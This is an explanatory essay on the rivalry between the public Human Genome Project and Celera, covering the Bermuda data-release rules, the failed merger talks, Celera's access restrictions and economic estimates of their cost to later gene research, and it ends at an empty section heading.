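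The race could also have delayed the genome, since a rival speeds up a public project only if the project's funders respond by spending more. Venter suggested that the public project leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse, and in June 1998 a House subcommittee held a hearing on what Celera meant for federal funding. Its members saw no reason to stop paying. If Congress had withdrawn the money, the Sanger Centre would have been left working on its third of the genome with few partners. The Wellcome Trust did not answer to Congress, and several participants think its decision of 13 May strengthened the Americans' resolve.

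### What speed cost

The Scientist's *Public or private?* reports that on 26 June 2000 the public side's clones covered 97% of the genome. The centres had sequenced 87%, but only 24% met the finished standard. When a CNN reporter in London asked why they hadn't waited until they were done, Dexter answered that they had always said there would be a draft by 2000, although they had been saying so for only fifteen months.

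The finished standard allowed one error in 10,000 bases, while the draft standard allowed one in 100. Gene hunters could tolerate the draft's errors, but scientists who needed long stretches that were unbroken or highly accurate had to wait, as the planners had warned in 1998. The draft also took staff and machines away from finishing. On the path that Waterston described in Houston, the centres would have finished roughly 40% of the genome by June 2000.

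Finishing took another 34 months, about twice the 16 months from Houston to the draft. Eight scientists each took responsibility for a group of chromosomes, and the managers had all of the roughly 27,000 joins between neighbouring clones checked. By April 2003 the centres had finished more than 98% of the gene-containing part of the genome to the full standard.

So the loss of quality on the public side lasted less than three years. The public funders did pay for finishing, though the fear that nobody would was not foolish. The Department of Energy's representative at the 2023 reunion recalled colleagues at the department who considered the genome done and wanted the money for other work. Celera had never intended to close its gaps by hand. If the public funders had stopped in 2000, scientists would have had two drafts and no plan for a finished genome.

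### What the public project did to Celera's pace

In March 1999, when the public side moved the target date for its draft to spring 2000, Celera still expected to finish by the end of 2001, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN GENOME*. Celera spent that summer sequencing the fruit fly as a test and started on human DNA only in September.

In January 2000 Venter's company, Celera, announced that it would stop at fourfold coverage instead of tenfold, and that its own reads and the public data together covered 90% of the genome. Sulston was furious, because readers took this to mean that Celera had done nine times as much as the public project. Celera had 1.75-fold coverage at the time. By the coverage formula, that is enough to reach about 83% of the bases, close to the 81% the company claimed, but it is too little to assemble. Over dinner in May 1998, Lander had predicted that Celera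 would publicise percentages calculated from the formula long before it had a genome to show.

Without the public data, Celera would have needed to continue sequencing to tenfold coverage. It would have finished the reads in about November 2000 at full capacity, or in about March 2001 at its average pace, still within its original target. The public project therefore saved Celera perhaps five to nine months. It also gave the company a reason to stop early, since customers would have had little use for a tenfold genome that arrived months after a free draft.

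## How the public project kept the sequence open

The free draft that undercut Celera resulted from a rule that the public project's scientists agreed on in Bermuda in February 1996, 27 months before Venter launched the company. Under these Bermuda Principles, the sequencing centres had to publish their data almost as fast as they produced it. Scientists usually release data only after publishing a paper, as Contreras points out in *Bermuda's Legacy* (2010).

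### What the centres had to release, and how fast

The rule covered all human sequence from centres with funding for large-scale sequencing. Centres had to release unfinished sequence, every day if possible, once their software had joined overlapping reads into a stretch of more than 1,000 bases. Two overlapping reads could be enough. Sulston and Waterston, who proposed the rule, considered 1,000 bases the shortest stretch likely to be accurate.

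The centres had to submit finished sequence immediately to the public databases, GenBank in the US and its counterparts in Europe and Japan. The three databases exchanged new entries daily. At first they did not accept unfinished data, so the centres posted it on their own websites until GenBank opened a special division for it.

The Bermuda agreement on data release was less strict than its reputation suggests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* reproduces the agreed text, under which "some centres" would release data daily and everyone else would do so "as soon as possible". The participants also acknowledged that national laws might get in the way. Over the next few years, the project's leaders changed the details of the agreement and widened its scope.

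| Year | Data | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 (NIH and Department of Energy grants only) | Maps and sequence | Six months |
| 1996 | Human sequence, stretches over 1,000 bases | Daily if possible |
| 1997 | Human sequence, stretches over 2,000 bases | Daily |
| 1998 | The same for the mouse, then for the project's other organisms | Daily |
| 2000 (NIH grants) | Raw shotgun reads | One week |

A centre also had to announce which regions of the genome it meant to sequence, so that others would not duplicate the work. From 1997 it could reserve a region for at most a year, and its total reservations could not exceed about three times the amount of sequence it had released the year before. A centre that withheld its data would therefore lose the right to reserve new regions.

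### How the funders enforced it

Sulston wrote the principles on a whiteboard and the participants endorsed them by a show of hands. The official reports call the vote unanimous, but Maynard Olson, who boycotted the meeting, doubts that even a majority supported the principles. Few people in the room had the authority to commit their governments.

The public project kept the sequence open mainly through the conditions on its funding. In 1996 the Wellcome Trust required daily release in its sequencing grants, and that April NIH required rapid release in its own. At yearly meetings, each centre's output was compared with what it had promised, and only public sequence counted. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, called this "punishment by public humiliation".

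The German research ministry allowed its scientists to keep data confidential for up to six months, and then gave a group of eight drug and chemical companies three months' privileged access to it. In March 1997 Collins and Patrinos wrote to the ministry that a country with such a policy was not, in their opinion, taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly DM20 million unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing centres from the policy. It later said it could not trace any patents to the companies' early access.

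Japan's funding agency held finished sequence for about three months while it was checked. In March 1998 Collins, Patrinos and Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust complained about the delay in a letter to Ken-ichi Matsubara of Osaka University, a leading figure in Japanese genome research. The agency never adopted the rule in writing but let its scientists follow it. China had to accept the rule to join the project in 1999. NIH and the Trust could press other countries this hard because they could have sequenced the genome without them.

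Even so, daily release was often only a target. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that a month before the Bermuda meeting, the Sanger Centre was releasing unfinished data weekly, while St. Louis was doing so nightly. In 1997 some centres released data only every three months. Compliance became easier once five large centres were doing most of the sequencing.

### From worms to humans

The practice came from research on the nematode worm, which the biologist Sydney Brenner started in Cambridge in the 1960s. Worm researchers shared results before publication through a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, and at regular workshops. When Sulston began mapping the worm's genome in 1983, he needed other laboratories to tell him where their genes lay on the map, which they in turn needed to find the genes. He sent out updates on magnetic tape, often a month or more apart. In 1989 he and his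 colleagues taped the nearly complete map to a wall at a conference. Watson saw it and decided the human project should copy the worm biologists' methods, including the way they shared data.

For several years Sulston and Waterston released only finished worm sequence, because they didn't want colleagues to build on errors. Better assembly software from Phil Green's laboratory changed their minds, and in late 1994 they began releasing unfinished data daily, human as well as worm. They had been doing so for more than three years when Celera appeared.

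Olson was furious about the Bermuda rule. He favoured open data and had no wish to patent sequences, but he thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machines were working. Venter, then still at his nonprofit institute, and his colleague Mark Adams argued in *Science* that scientists should be careful about releasing unreviewed data. Others at the Bermuda meeting asked why release had to be daily. The mouse mappers had just cut their limit from 90 days to 30, and a plant genome project allowed three months.

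These objections were reasonable. Monthly release would probably have been enough to coordinate the work and catch errors. The better argument for speed was fairness. The big centres were getting most of the money, and a month's delay would have given their staff a month's head start on every interesting gene. Sulston said that immediate release would "avoid any suspicion" of that advantage, and that anyone who distrusted unfinished data could ignore it. Many people used it, including Tom Maniatis at Harvard, who searched the new data every night for genes active in nerve cells.

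### Publishing first to block patents

Publishing a sequence also made it harder to patent, because an invention has to be new and not obvious, and a patent examiner can cite anything already in a public database as grounds for rejection. This was important in 1996 because companies had filed for patents on tens of thousands of gene fragments whose function nobody knew.

NIH could not simply forbid its grantees to seek patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities and businesses keep the rights to what they invented with federal money. Instead, NIH announced that raw sequence was "inappropriate material for patent filing" and that it would watch for applications to patent it. Its sequencing centres seem to have complied.

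The project's leaders did not oppose gene patents in general. They wanted the bare sequence to be public partly so that whoever worked out what a gene did could patent a drug or a test. In the US, an inventor could still apply for a patent up to a year after publication. European law had no such grace period, so daily release threatened patents on well-understood genes too. This helps explain the German and French governments' reluctance.

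A bigger weakness of early release was that it protected only what the public side sequenced first. The centres were working through the whole genome, and genes take up only a small part of it. Olson later called this the "worst possible technical strategy" for heading off gene patents. NIH could have started with the genes by sequencing the DNA copies that Venter was sampling. Watson decided against it, partly because he expected other laboratories to do it anyway, and partly because it might give the big centres an unfair advantage over small ones. Cook-Deegan (2006), in *The science commons in health research*, judges the decision a mistake in retrospect, because it left the most valuable part of the genome to Incyte and Human Genome Sciences.

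### Drug companies that paid for open data

Through a programme called the Merck Gene Index, Merck paid Waterston's laboratory to sequence gene fragments and put them in GenBank within 48 hours. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck paid through a nonprofit arm and had to show that it got no early access.

Cook-Deegan suggests that Merck kept genes out of the hands of small companies that would charge for them, and also earned good publicity and the goodwill of scientists whose help it needed. By using its nonprofit arm, Merck also avoided having to justify the spending to shareholders as an investment.

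Five years later the same problem arose with SNPs (single-nucleotide polymorphisms), places where people's DNA differs by a single base. Researchers use them as markers to find genes that affect disease. Companies including Celera were looking for SNPs and applying for patents on them. A chip that tests for genetic differences can carry hundreds of thousands of DNA fragments, so its maker might have needed hundreds of licences from patent holders.

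In 1999 ten drug companies and several academic centres formed the SNP Consortium, which found SNPs, applied for patents on them and then abandoned the applications. The applications gave the consortium legal standing as an inventor if somebody else claimed the same SNP. Once the consortium had abandoned the applications, anyone could use the SNPs for free.

The drug companies valued patents on their own products, but they paid for this because they needed to use SNPs that others wanted to sell. Cook-Deegan thinks it would be "foolhardy" to expect industry to do this consistently. Both cases depended on large firms that were rich enough to pay and felt threatened by smaller ones. Patients and university scientists benefited from that rivalry but had no control over it.

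### The merger talks

Celera's arrival made the daily-release rule more important politically. In June 1998 Collins defended the public project before Congress by contrasting its daily releases with Celera's promise of quarterly ones, which the company's shareholders could drop at any time. Waterston believes the Bermuda agreement would not have had the same impact without Celera.

Yet eighteen months after that hearing, the project's leaders were ready to compromise. By the autumn of 1999 Harold Varmus, then director of NIH, and others had concluded that Celera's methods worked well enough that cooperation was worth considering. The two sides met at Dulles airport on 29 December. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rush to Crack Genetic Code Breeds Trouble*, the public side offered to merge the data, write a joint paper and give Celera exclusive rights over the combined product for six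 to twelve months.

Celera wanted exclusive rights for up to five years to supply the data to commercial users, including any improvements the public centres made later. The Sanger Institute's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000), the public side's announcement, puts the figure at up to four years. Celera also wanted academic scientists to get the data from its website, and it wanted control over products such as DNA chips. Tony White, who ran Celera's parent company, told the newspaper that six to twelve months was "pretty meaningless".

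According to the public side, Venter did not reply to it in January or February. In late February its negotiators sent Celera a letter setting out their objections, and in early March the Wellcome Trust released the letter to the press before the deadline for an answer. Michael Morgan of the Trust said Celera's silence had frustrated him. Venter called the release a "low-life thing to do", according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British genetics charity. White called it "slimy" and objected to the word "monopoly", but he did not dispute the letter's account of what Celera had asked for.

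In the talks, the public project's leaders were prepared to accept up to a year of commercial exclusivity in return for a better genome sooner, but they refused several years of it. The outcome also depended on Celera's bargaining position, because the company could use the public data without a deal. Its negotiators said that if the talks failed, they would use the data in a paper of their own. The letter called this "a breach of scientific ethics", but the Bermuda Principles gave the public side no way to prevent it.

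### The Clinton–Blair statement

On 14 March 2000, a week after the collapse of the talks became public, President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, issued a joint statement praising the rapid release of raw human sequence and urging scientists everywhere to adopt the practice. Clinton's advisers had worried that people would take the statement for an attack on gene patents. Investors did, partly because the White House press secretary had misunderstood it too, and the Nasdaq biotechnology index had one of its worst days up to then.

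At a midday briefing, Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, told reporters that the statement did not change patent policy or require anyone to release anything, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Dr. Neal Lane* (2000). When a reporter said that technology shares were falling in response, Lane answered, "I see no reason to connect the two." Asked next about Celera, whose shares had dropped by almost $14 since the morning, he said he understood that the company supported the statement. He added that Venter had told him he wanted to make the raw data available, so the only question was how and when.

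Maxson Jones and her co-authors treat the crash as the result of a misunderstanding about patents, and for much of the industry it was. Celera's investors also had a more sensible reason to sell. A reporter at the briefing said that analysts thought the statement would make it harder for companies to sell their data. Lane could truthfully deny that the government was forcing companies to do anything, but Collins had just told the same reporters that the public centres had already put close to 2 billion bases into GenBank and would cover 90% of the genome by summer. The free public data had been growing for months, and it was the real threat to a company selling access to the same sequence.

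The public project and Celera were soon talking again. *The New York Times* reported in *Rivals in the Race to Decode Human DNA Agree to Cooperate* that Celera's demand for protection against rivals reselling its data had been a regular obstacle. The leaders agreed to make a joint announcement in June 2000 and publish simultaneously, but they did not merge their data.

### The exception at *Science*

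Publication gave the scientific community another way to get Celera's data into the open. By 1992 at least 36 journals required authors to deposit their sequences in a public database. *Science* had such a rule, but its editors let Celera publish in February 2001 while keeping the sequence on the company's own website. In return, academic and nonprofit researchers got free access and could patent discoveries they made with the data without owing Celera anything, while companies needed an agreement with Celera.

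*Science* gave up the principle that anyone who reads a paper can check it and build on it on the same terms. Without the exception, Celera might not have published at all, and academics would have had less access. But the exception left other journals and authors unsure what the rules were. In October 2001, partly because of Celera, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, set up a committee to settle the matter. Its 2003 report, *Sharing publication-related data and materials*, describes publishing as an exchange in which authors get credit and must disclose their findings in a form others can build on. Under the report's principles, commercial authors have the same duty as everyone else, and everyone should be equally able to benefit. Celera's terms would not have met this standard because they treated companies differently from universities.

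### Beaten to publication with one's own data

Openness put the people who did the sequencing at a disadvantage. Scientists build careers on papers, and anyone could download a centre's data and publish an analysis before the centre did. In Genome Biology's *Revisiting Bermuda* (2003), Collins complained that people who "had not produced a single base pair of that sequence" were publishing papers describing an organism's genome. Some of these papers did not say where the data came from. A dispute over the genome of *Giardia*, an intestinal parasite, appeared in *Science* in 2002.

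NIH's 2000 policy let anyone use the data, but only the centre that had generated it could publish the first assembly of a complete genome or another large-scale analysis. Scientists then argued over how long a centre could hold that right before publishing. Lander, who had seen Celera publish with the public project's data, was among those who pressed for a new agreement.

In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust brought about 40 people together in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, among them sequencers, data users and journal editors. The Trust's report on the meeting, *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), divides responsibility for data sharing among three groups. Producers should release data early and without restrictions. Users should cite the producers and respect their interest in publishing the first full analysis. Funders should pay for the databases and support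 the producers. The report applies these responsibilities to "community resource projects", which exist mainly to make data or materials for other scientists, and does not extend them to ordinary laboratory research.

The Fort Lauderdale meeting relied on users' good manners to let the data's producers publish first. NIH's genome institute then proposed to drop its ban on scooping the producers and to accept occasional abuse in return for immediate release. This favoured users over producers, which a large centre with guaranteed funding could accept more easily than a young scientist who needed the paper. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist at the meeting, thought the duty to release data immediately should fall only on "big expensive monopolistic projects". Geoffrey Duyk, chief scientific officer of the biotechnology company Exelixis, predicted that sequencing would soon be cheap enough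 for individual laboratories to produce data on that scale, and nobody had worked out how those data would be released.

### How well the norm has held

Duyk was right about the technology, and the release rules have become slower since. *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons* (Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones, 2017) traces the changes. In the mid-2000s, an American programme searching for genetic variants linked to disease gave scientists who contributed data nine months in which only they could submit papers on it. The 2014 NIH policy allowed several months for checking human data and let the database withhold them for six months, which was also the limit in 1992, before the Bermuda meeting. For data from other organisms, the policy let scientists wait until they published. Some of the change was unavoidable, because data from identifiable patients raise privacy problems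 that an anonymous reference genome did not.

Data-sharing rules have not guaranteed access either. By 2021 repositories around the world held genetic data on tens of millions of people, and journals and funders had adopted the principle that anyone should be able to get the data behind a published genome study. *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (Powell, 2021, in *Nature*) reported that scientists were still struggling to keep the information free. The most likely reason is that the pressure that worked in the 1990s is hard to repeat. NIH and the Wellcome Trust were then paying for nearly all of the sequencing, at a few centres whose output they could check every night. No two funders have that much control over the laboratories that sequence human genomes now.

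## How Celera's restrictions worked and what they cost later research

Celera controlled its sequence by attaching conditions to access, whereas the public project's funders had used grant conditions to keep theirs open. From February 2001 anyone could view Celera's genome free of charge if they accepted terms on how they used it. In the economic study *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010, revised 2013), Williams estimated that these terms reduced follow-on research, meaning later science and products that build on an earlier discovery, by 20 to 30% for the genes that only Celera had sequenced.

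### Terms and prices

Celera put its assembled genome on its website and gave it away on DVD, but users had to promise not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Celera submits genome draft* includes a statement by *Science* on the terms it had agreed with Celera. Academics could download up to a million bases freely but had to sign for longer downloads. Smaglik (2000) reported that privately funded users had to sign an agreement not to commercialise their results.

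Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data* gives the academic limit as a million bases a week. That was plenty for studying one gene, since the median human gene is about 17,000 bases long. Obtaining the entire genome to compare it with that of another species would have taken 56 years at that rate without a signed agreement. Russo reports in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd* that specialists in computer analysis of genomes were among the most unhappy. They also objected that Celera had not put its sequence in GenBank, where scientists normally searched.

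Celera could hardly have let users redistribute its sequence and kept its business. If one user had posted the sequence in GenBank, anyone could have downloaded it there and used or resold it without being bound by Celera's contract. To stop a rival database company from selling its data, Celera therefore had to forbid all users to pass the data on, including academics who had no wish to sell anything.

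Paying subscribers got the whole database, along with Celera's software and its notes on where the genes were and what they might do. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, and universities and nonprofit institutes paid between $7,500 and $15,000 for each laboratory. The total for a whole university could be much higher, and Times Higher Education's *Scientists sign up to view book of life* (2001) reported that British universities were about to sign six-figure deals. When the biotechnology company Immunex subscribed for five years, an analyst quoted by Pihl-Carey estimated the contract was worth $25 million to $50 million.

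Anyone who wanted to use the data commercially also had to negotiate a licence with Celera. Venter had told Congress that Celera, unlike some competitors, would not charge its database users royalties on their discoveries. Outsiders could not check this because the contracts were private, but The Motley Fool, an investment-advice company, reported that the Immunex deal included royalty sharing.

The public project was going to publish the same genes by 2003, so Celera's customers were paying to have them sooner. Williams quotes Venter as saying that three drug companies subscribed "knowing damn well" that the sequence would be free within two years.

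### What Celera had promised

*Random Shotgun Fire* (Goodman, 1998), an editorial in *Genome Research*, described the new company's commitments a few weeks after Venter announced the company. Venter repeated most of them to a House subcommittee that June.

| | Plan in 1998 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Human genome within three years | Draft in just over two |
| Data during the project | Public release every three months | Subscribers only |
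| Completed genome | In the public domain | On Celera's website under contract from 2001, released to the public in July 2005 |
| Gene patents | 100 to 300 sets of genes | 6,500 provisional applications by late 1999, few patents granted |
| Income | Sales of a database and software | As planned, until 2005 |

In April 2000 Venter returned to the same subcommittee. By then, according to The Washington Times (2000), Celera meant to release nothing until its map of the genome was complete. In *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D* (Venter, 2000), he promised to put the finished sequence on the company's website with "no restrictions on how scientists can use this data". The only protection he mentioned would stop other database companies from selling it. Within eight months, Celera and *Science* had agreed on download limits and signed promises.

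Venter also objected to the claim that Celera was keeping its data secret, saying that nobody accuses a newspaper of secrecy just because it charges for subscriptions. The comparison is fair on price, but newspaper readers can repeat what they learn to anyone, whereas Celera's users could not pass on the sequence.

The *Los Angeles Times* had accused Venter of misleading the subcommittee, because he had spoken of 300 patents and Celera had filed 6,500 provisional applications. He replied that a provisional application only records a discovery with the patent office and lapses after a year unless the applicant files a full one. Celera, he said, would use the year to choose the few hundred genes that mattered medically. He described the law accurately, but it is harder to tell whether Celera would have limited itself to a few hundred genes, because the patent office rejected most of the applications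 the company did pursue.

Celera had no obligation to follow its 1998 plan, which was a statement of intent. The company expected to make its money by selling the data it had offered to release.

### Genes that only Celera had

Celera's draft contained 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, about 6% of the 27,882 human genes in Williams's data. Celera stopped sequencing human DNA after its draft, but the public centres continued, and by the end of 2003 they had sequenced all of these genes. Celera lost control of each gene when it appeared in the public databases. Williams could therefore compare genes that Celera had controlled for a year or two with genes that had always been public.

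She treated each gene as public from the first year any of its RNA copies appeared in RefSeq, an NIH database. She then counted the scientific papers on each gene from 2001 to 2009 in Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man, a catalogue of research linking genes to diseases and other traits. The catalogue also grades how certain each link is. To track products, she used GeneTests.org, a directory where laboratories list the genetic tests they offer. One gene in her data, RAX2, became public in 2001. A 2004 paper linked it to two eye diseases that damage sight, and by 2009 several laboratories offered a test for one of them.

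The simplest comparison is between Celera's genes and the 2,851 others that scientists first sequenced in 2001.

| By 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

At the same rates as the other genes, Celera's genes would have led to about 1,470 more scientific papers and about 40 more tests for patients.

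### Whether Celera's genes were simply less interesting

These gaps overstate the effect of Celera's terms because public researchers, besides sequencing DNA in bulk, targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. The genes left for Celera to sequence first were therefore probably less interesting to researchers on average. Williams checked this by counting the papers published on each gene between 1970 and 2000, before most of the genes had been sequenced. Celera's genes had fewer papers in every year.

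She therefore adjusted for those earlier papers, then also for each gene's location on the chromosomes, because scientists may have concentrated on gene-rich regions. The table gives the remaining gap as a share of the average for all genes.

| | No adjustment | Adjusted for earlier papers | Adjusted for location too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2001 to 2009 | 40% | 15% | 12% |
| Tentative link or better | 36% | 35% | 28% |
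| Well-established link | 33% | 21% | 17% |
| Diagnostic test | 38% | 23% | 22% |

Most of the gap in papers disappears after adjustment, so much of it reflected which genes Celera happened to hold. The gap in knowledge about what the genes do shrinks much less. Williams describes the adjusted losses as about 20 to 30%, which is a fair summary of the table as a whole but too high for papers.

An adjustment can only deal with differences that someone has measured, so she also compared each gene with itself before and after it became public. For gene *g* in year *y*, she estimated

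outcome = α + δ(g) + γ(y) + β × celera(g, y) + error

The term δ(g) accounts for everything about a gene that stays constant over time, including how interesting it is. The term γ(y) accounts for whatever affected all genes in a given year, such as a change in research funding. The variable celera(g, y) equals 1 while only Celera has the gene and 0 afterwards, so β measures the effect of Celera's control. Under that control, a gene had 0.11 fewer papers a year (45% of the average) and was 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a known link to a trait (22% of the average).

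The number of papers on a gene rose in the first year after the gene became public and stayed at the higher level. Williams found no burst of papers followed by a fall, which would have appeared if scientists had merely been holding back finished papers until Celera's terms lapsed.

Her most convincing comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public centres sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier papers on the genes do not predict which were sequenced first, so luck seems to have decided which ones spent an extra year under Celera's terms. The number of papers rose in 2002 for the first group and in 2003 for the second, and after that it was about the same for both groups each year. But scientists' knowledge of the second group stayed about a year behind their knowledge of the first.

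So an extra year under Celera's terms set research on a gene back by about a year, and scientists had not made up the difference by 2009. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall loss, because the groups are small and the gap between them is statistically significant in only four of the years, two of them only by a lenient standard.

All of these estimates compare some genes with others, so they don't show whether research was lost or moved to other genes. If scientists put off by Celera's terms worked on public genes instead, the loss to science as a whole would be smaller than 20 to 30% of the work on Celera's genes. Williams acknowledges this and cites surveys in which biomedical researchers said that restricted access to materials or data affected their choice of projects.

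### Why free viewing was not enough

In theory, Celera's terms need not have prevented any worthwhile work. Suppose the drug company Pfizer thinks of a diagnostic test based on one of Celera's genes. If the test is worth more than it costs to develop, both companies gain from a licence, so they should agree on one.

Pfizer has more bargaining power before it pays for the research, because it can still walk away and Celera has to leave it a share of the profit. Once the money is spent, Celera can demand much more, so Pfizer would want a licence first. But Celera's agreements frequently, if not always, left licensing until after the discovery, and one study of chemical and pharmaceutical companies found that only 23% of their licences were signed beforehand. Negotiating early is also risky, since Pfizer would have to explain its idea to a company that was developing gene-based products itself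 and might copy it. Celera also could not know what the test would cost Pfizer to develop, so it might ask too much and lose the deal.

Academics did not need a licence for ordinary research, but Celera's terms probably discouraged some of them too. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution let her share the data with her own graduate students. Many academic biologists during the biotechnology boom also hoped their work would lead to a product, so having to promise not to commercialise it was a good reason to choose another gene.

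Williams's study does not separate the effects of the fees, the licences, the legal doubts and the sequences' absence from GenBank, which all began and ended together. A later study of gene patents helps somewhat to separate them, since a patent also requires a licence but does not keep the sequence out of public databases.

### Patents did not have the same effect

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research or products. This was surprising because many people had assumed that gene patents would hold research back, and some economists had cited the Celera results as evidence.

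About 30% of human genes appear in granted American patents, and 13.6% of those genes are used in a diagnostic test, compared with 6.2% of the rest. Comparing these figures directly would also be misleading, but in the other direction, because companies had applied for patents on the more promising genes. Scientists were already publishing more about these genes before anyone patented them.

Sampat and Williams therefore compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. Of 15,524 genes that appeared in applications filed from late November 2000, 4,858 ended up in a granted patent. The two groups had similar numbers of papers and clinical trials both before and after the applications. The estimates rule out patents having raised or lowered either measure by more than about 2%. Patented genes were 0.9 percentage points less likely to have a diagnostic test, against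 an average of 12%.

As a check, they used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. The patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less by chance, in some units by the last digit of the application number. An application that reaches a lenient examiner is more likely to succeed, whatever its merits. This comparison also showed only small effects, but it was much less precise and could not rule out a loss as large as 42% for diagnostic tests.

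Celera's terms and a gene patent look alike in economic theory, since both require a licence for commercial use. Sampat and Williams think the difference lies in disclosure. An applicant for a gene patent had to list the exact sequence, which went into GenBank and similar databases whether or not the patent was granted. Anyone could then find and study the gene, though someone might own the rights to products based on it. Celera's sequence was free to view, but anyone searching the usual databases would miss it. Fewer scientists therefore studied it, and fewer found commercial uses for it as a result.

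This explanation fits both results, and it also fits the immediate rise in papers when a gene became public. But Sampat and Williams offer it only as plausible, and other explanations are possible. Gene patents may have been narrower than people feared, so that researchers could work around them without a licence. The drug company Bristol Myers complained of giving up work on more than fifty cancer-related proteins because of other companies' gene patents, then licensed a method that avoided those patents. Uncertainty may also have hidden some of the harm, because nobody knew which applications would succeed until the patent office decided, and that could have deterred research on both groups of genes alike. The study also leaves out applications from before November 2000, including most of the early claims on gene fragments.

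Sampat and Williams take the contrast as a warning. If the law refuses patents, as the US Supreme Court did for some gene claims in the Myriad case of 2013, companies may turn to secrecy or contracts that do more damage. They say Celera did this when it hired a well-known lawyer to design its contract after largely failing to get patents. But Celera probably did not wait for its patents to fail before turning to contracts. Selling a database was part of its plan from the start, and it had five drug companies as subscribers by April 2000, within months of announcing its provisional patent applications. Patents would have supplemented the restricted database, and there is little reason to think Celera would have given it up to get them.

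Still, the two studies suggest that who owns a discovery matters less to later researchers than whether they can find it, copy it and share it with colleagues.

### The loss against the months gained

Williams does not judge whether Celera's entry into the race was good overall. If it made the public project work faster, research on every gene started sooner, and that gain could exceed the loss on the genes Celera controlled. She does not estimate that gain. The rough calculation below uses her results, but she did not make it.

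The middle of her range is a 25% loss on 6% of genes, or 1.5% of research on the whole genome (0.25 × 0.06). Over the nine years she studied, that amounts to about 1.6 months of work. A race that brought the whole genome forward by two months would therefore have made up for all the research lost to Celera's terms.

| Loss on each restricted gene | Celera controls 6% of genes | Celera controls every gene |
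|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 months | 22 months |
| 25% | 1.6 months | 27 months |
| 30% | 1.9 months | 32 months |

The middle column is probably about right, because a different method gives a similar answer. If each year under Celera's terms delayed research on a gene by a year, then research was delayed by about one year for 1,047 genes and about two years for 635. Averaged over all 27,882 genes, the delay is one month. The race probably brought the draft forward by one to two years, so with the public project running alongside Celera, the public gained much more than it lost.

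The last column shows roughly what would have happened if the public funders had withdrawn in 1998, as some people suggested. Celera's terms would have applied to nearly every gene, with no public centre to end them in 2003. The loss would have been about as large as the highest estimate of the time the race saved, or larger, and would have kept growing after 2009.

This column is much less certain. Williams measured what happened when 94% of genes were free and scientists could switch to them. Without free genes to switch to, more scientists might have accepted Celera's terms, which would make the loss smaller. But Celera could also have raised its prices, since its customers would no longer have been paying only to skip a two-year wait. The calculation counts all genes equally. Celera's 6% were less promising than average, and without the public project it would have controlled more promising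 genes too, such as those near the Huntington's gene.

Celera's restrictions therefore caused only a small loss to later research, largely because competition from the public project meant that they covered few genes and lasted two years at most.

### Paying a company to release its data

Williams suggests that the government or a charity could have paid Celera a lump sum and put its genes in the public domain, which would have been better than rewarding the company by letting it restrict access. The economist Michael Kremer proposed such buyouts for patents in 1998. Celera would have earned a return, and scientists would have had the 1,682 genes up to two years sooner.

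A buyout would probably have been affordable. Celera's revenue in its best year was $121 million, including subscriptions to its mouse data and software, while the public project was spending about $200 million a year. A buyer would have needed to pay only for early access, because everyone knew the human sequence would soon be free.

Agreeing on the price would have been difficult. In the merger talks of 1999 and 2000, the public side offered Celera up to a year of exclusive commercial rights, which was a form of payment, and Celera asked for as much as five years. A generous buyout would also have shown other companies that they could get paid for restricting access to something the public was about to produce anyway. A buyout makes more sense when a company has something that nobody else will have soon, which was true of Celera only briefly.

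### Celera stops selling data

Celera's subscription business did not last much longer than its head start. *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information* (Pollack, 2005) reports that the business had about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions as customers at its peak. Celera had aimed to be the "Bloomberg of biology", after the firm that sells financial data, but the public project was giving away much the same information. In 2002 Celera pushed Venter out and turned to developing drugs. Its sister company Applied Biosystems took over marketing the data.

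Genome Biology (2002) reported that Celera's main competitor, Incyte, had revenue of $220 million in 2001 and was also trying to become a drug company again.

Celera's revenue fell from $121 million in the year to June 2002 to about $30 million three years later, mostly because subscriptions ran out. Agres says in *Dueling Databases* that the company made hundreds of millions of dollars selling access, but it was still losing money. In April 2005 it said it would close its subscription service. It released 30 billion bases of human, mouse and rat sequence to the public from 1 July (date from Open Access News, *Celera moves genome data from fee to free*, 2005).

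By then much of the human data duplicated what was already public. The mouse and rat sequences were more useful, because Celera and the public laboratories had sequenced different strains. Collins called the release "wonderfully generous" and told Agres that he would be surprised if any company again built a business on selling basic data of this kind. Venter said he had strongly favoured the release, and recommended that other companies with data of "little or no commercial value" do the same.

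Applied Biosystems also had a commercial reason to give the data away. It sold tests for particular genetic variants, and its executives hoped that scientists who used the free sequence would order more tests. Celera held back some newer data, which it was using to develop diagnostic tests.

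## What happened to ethical and safety rules

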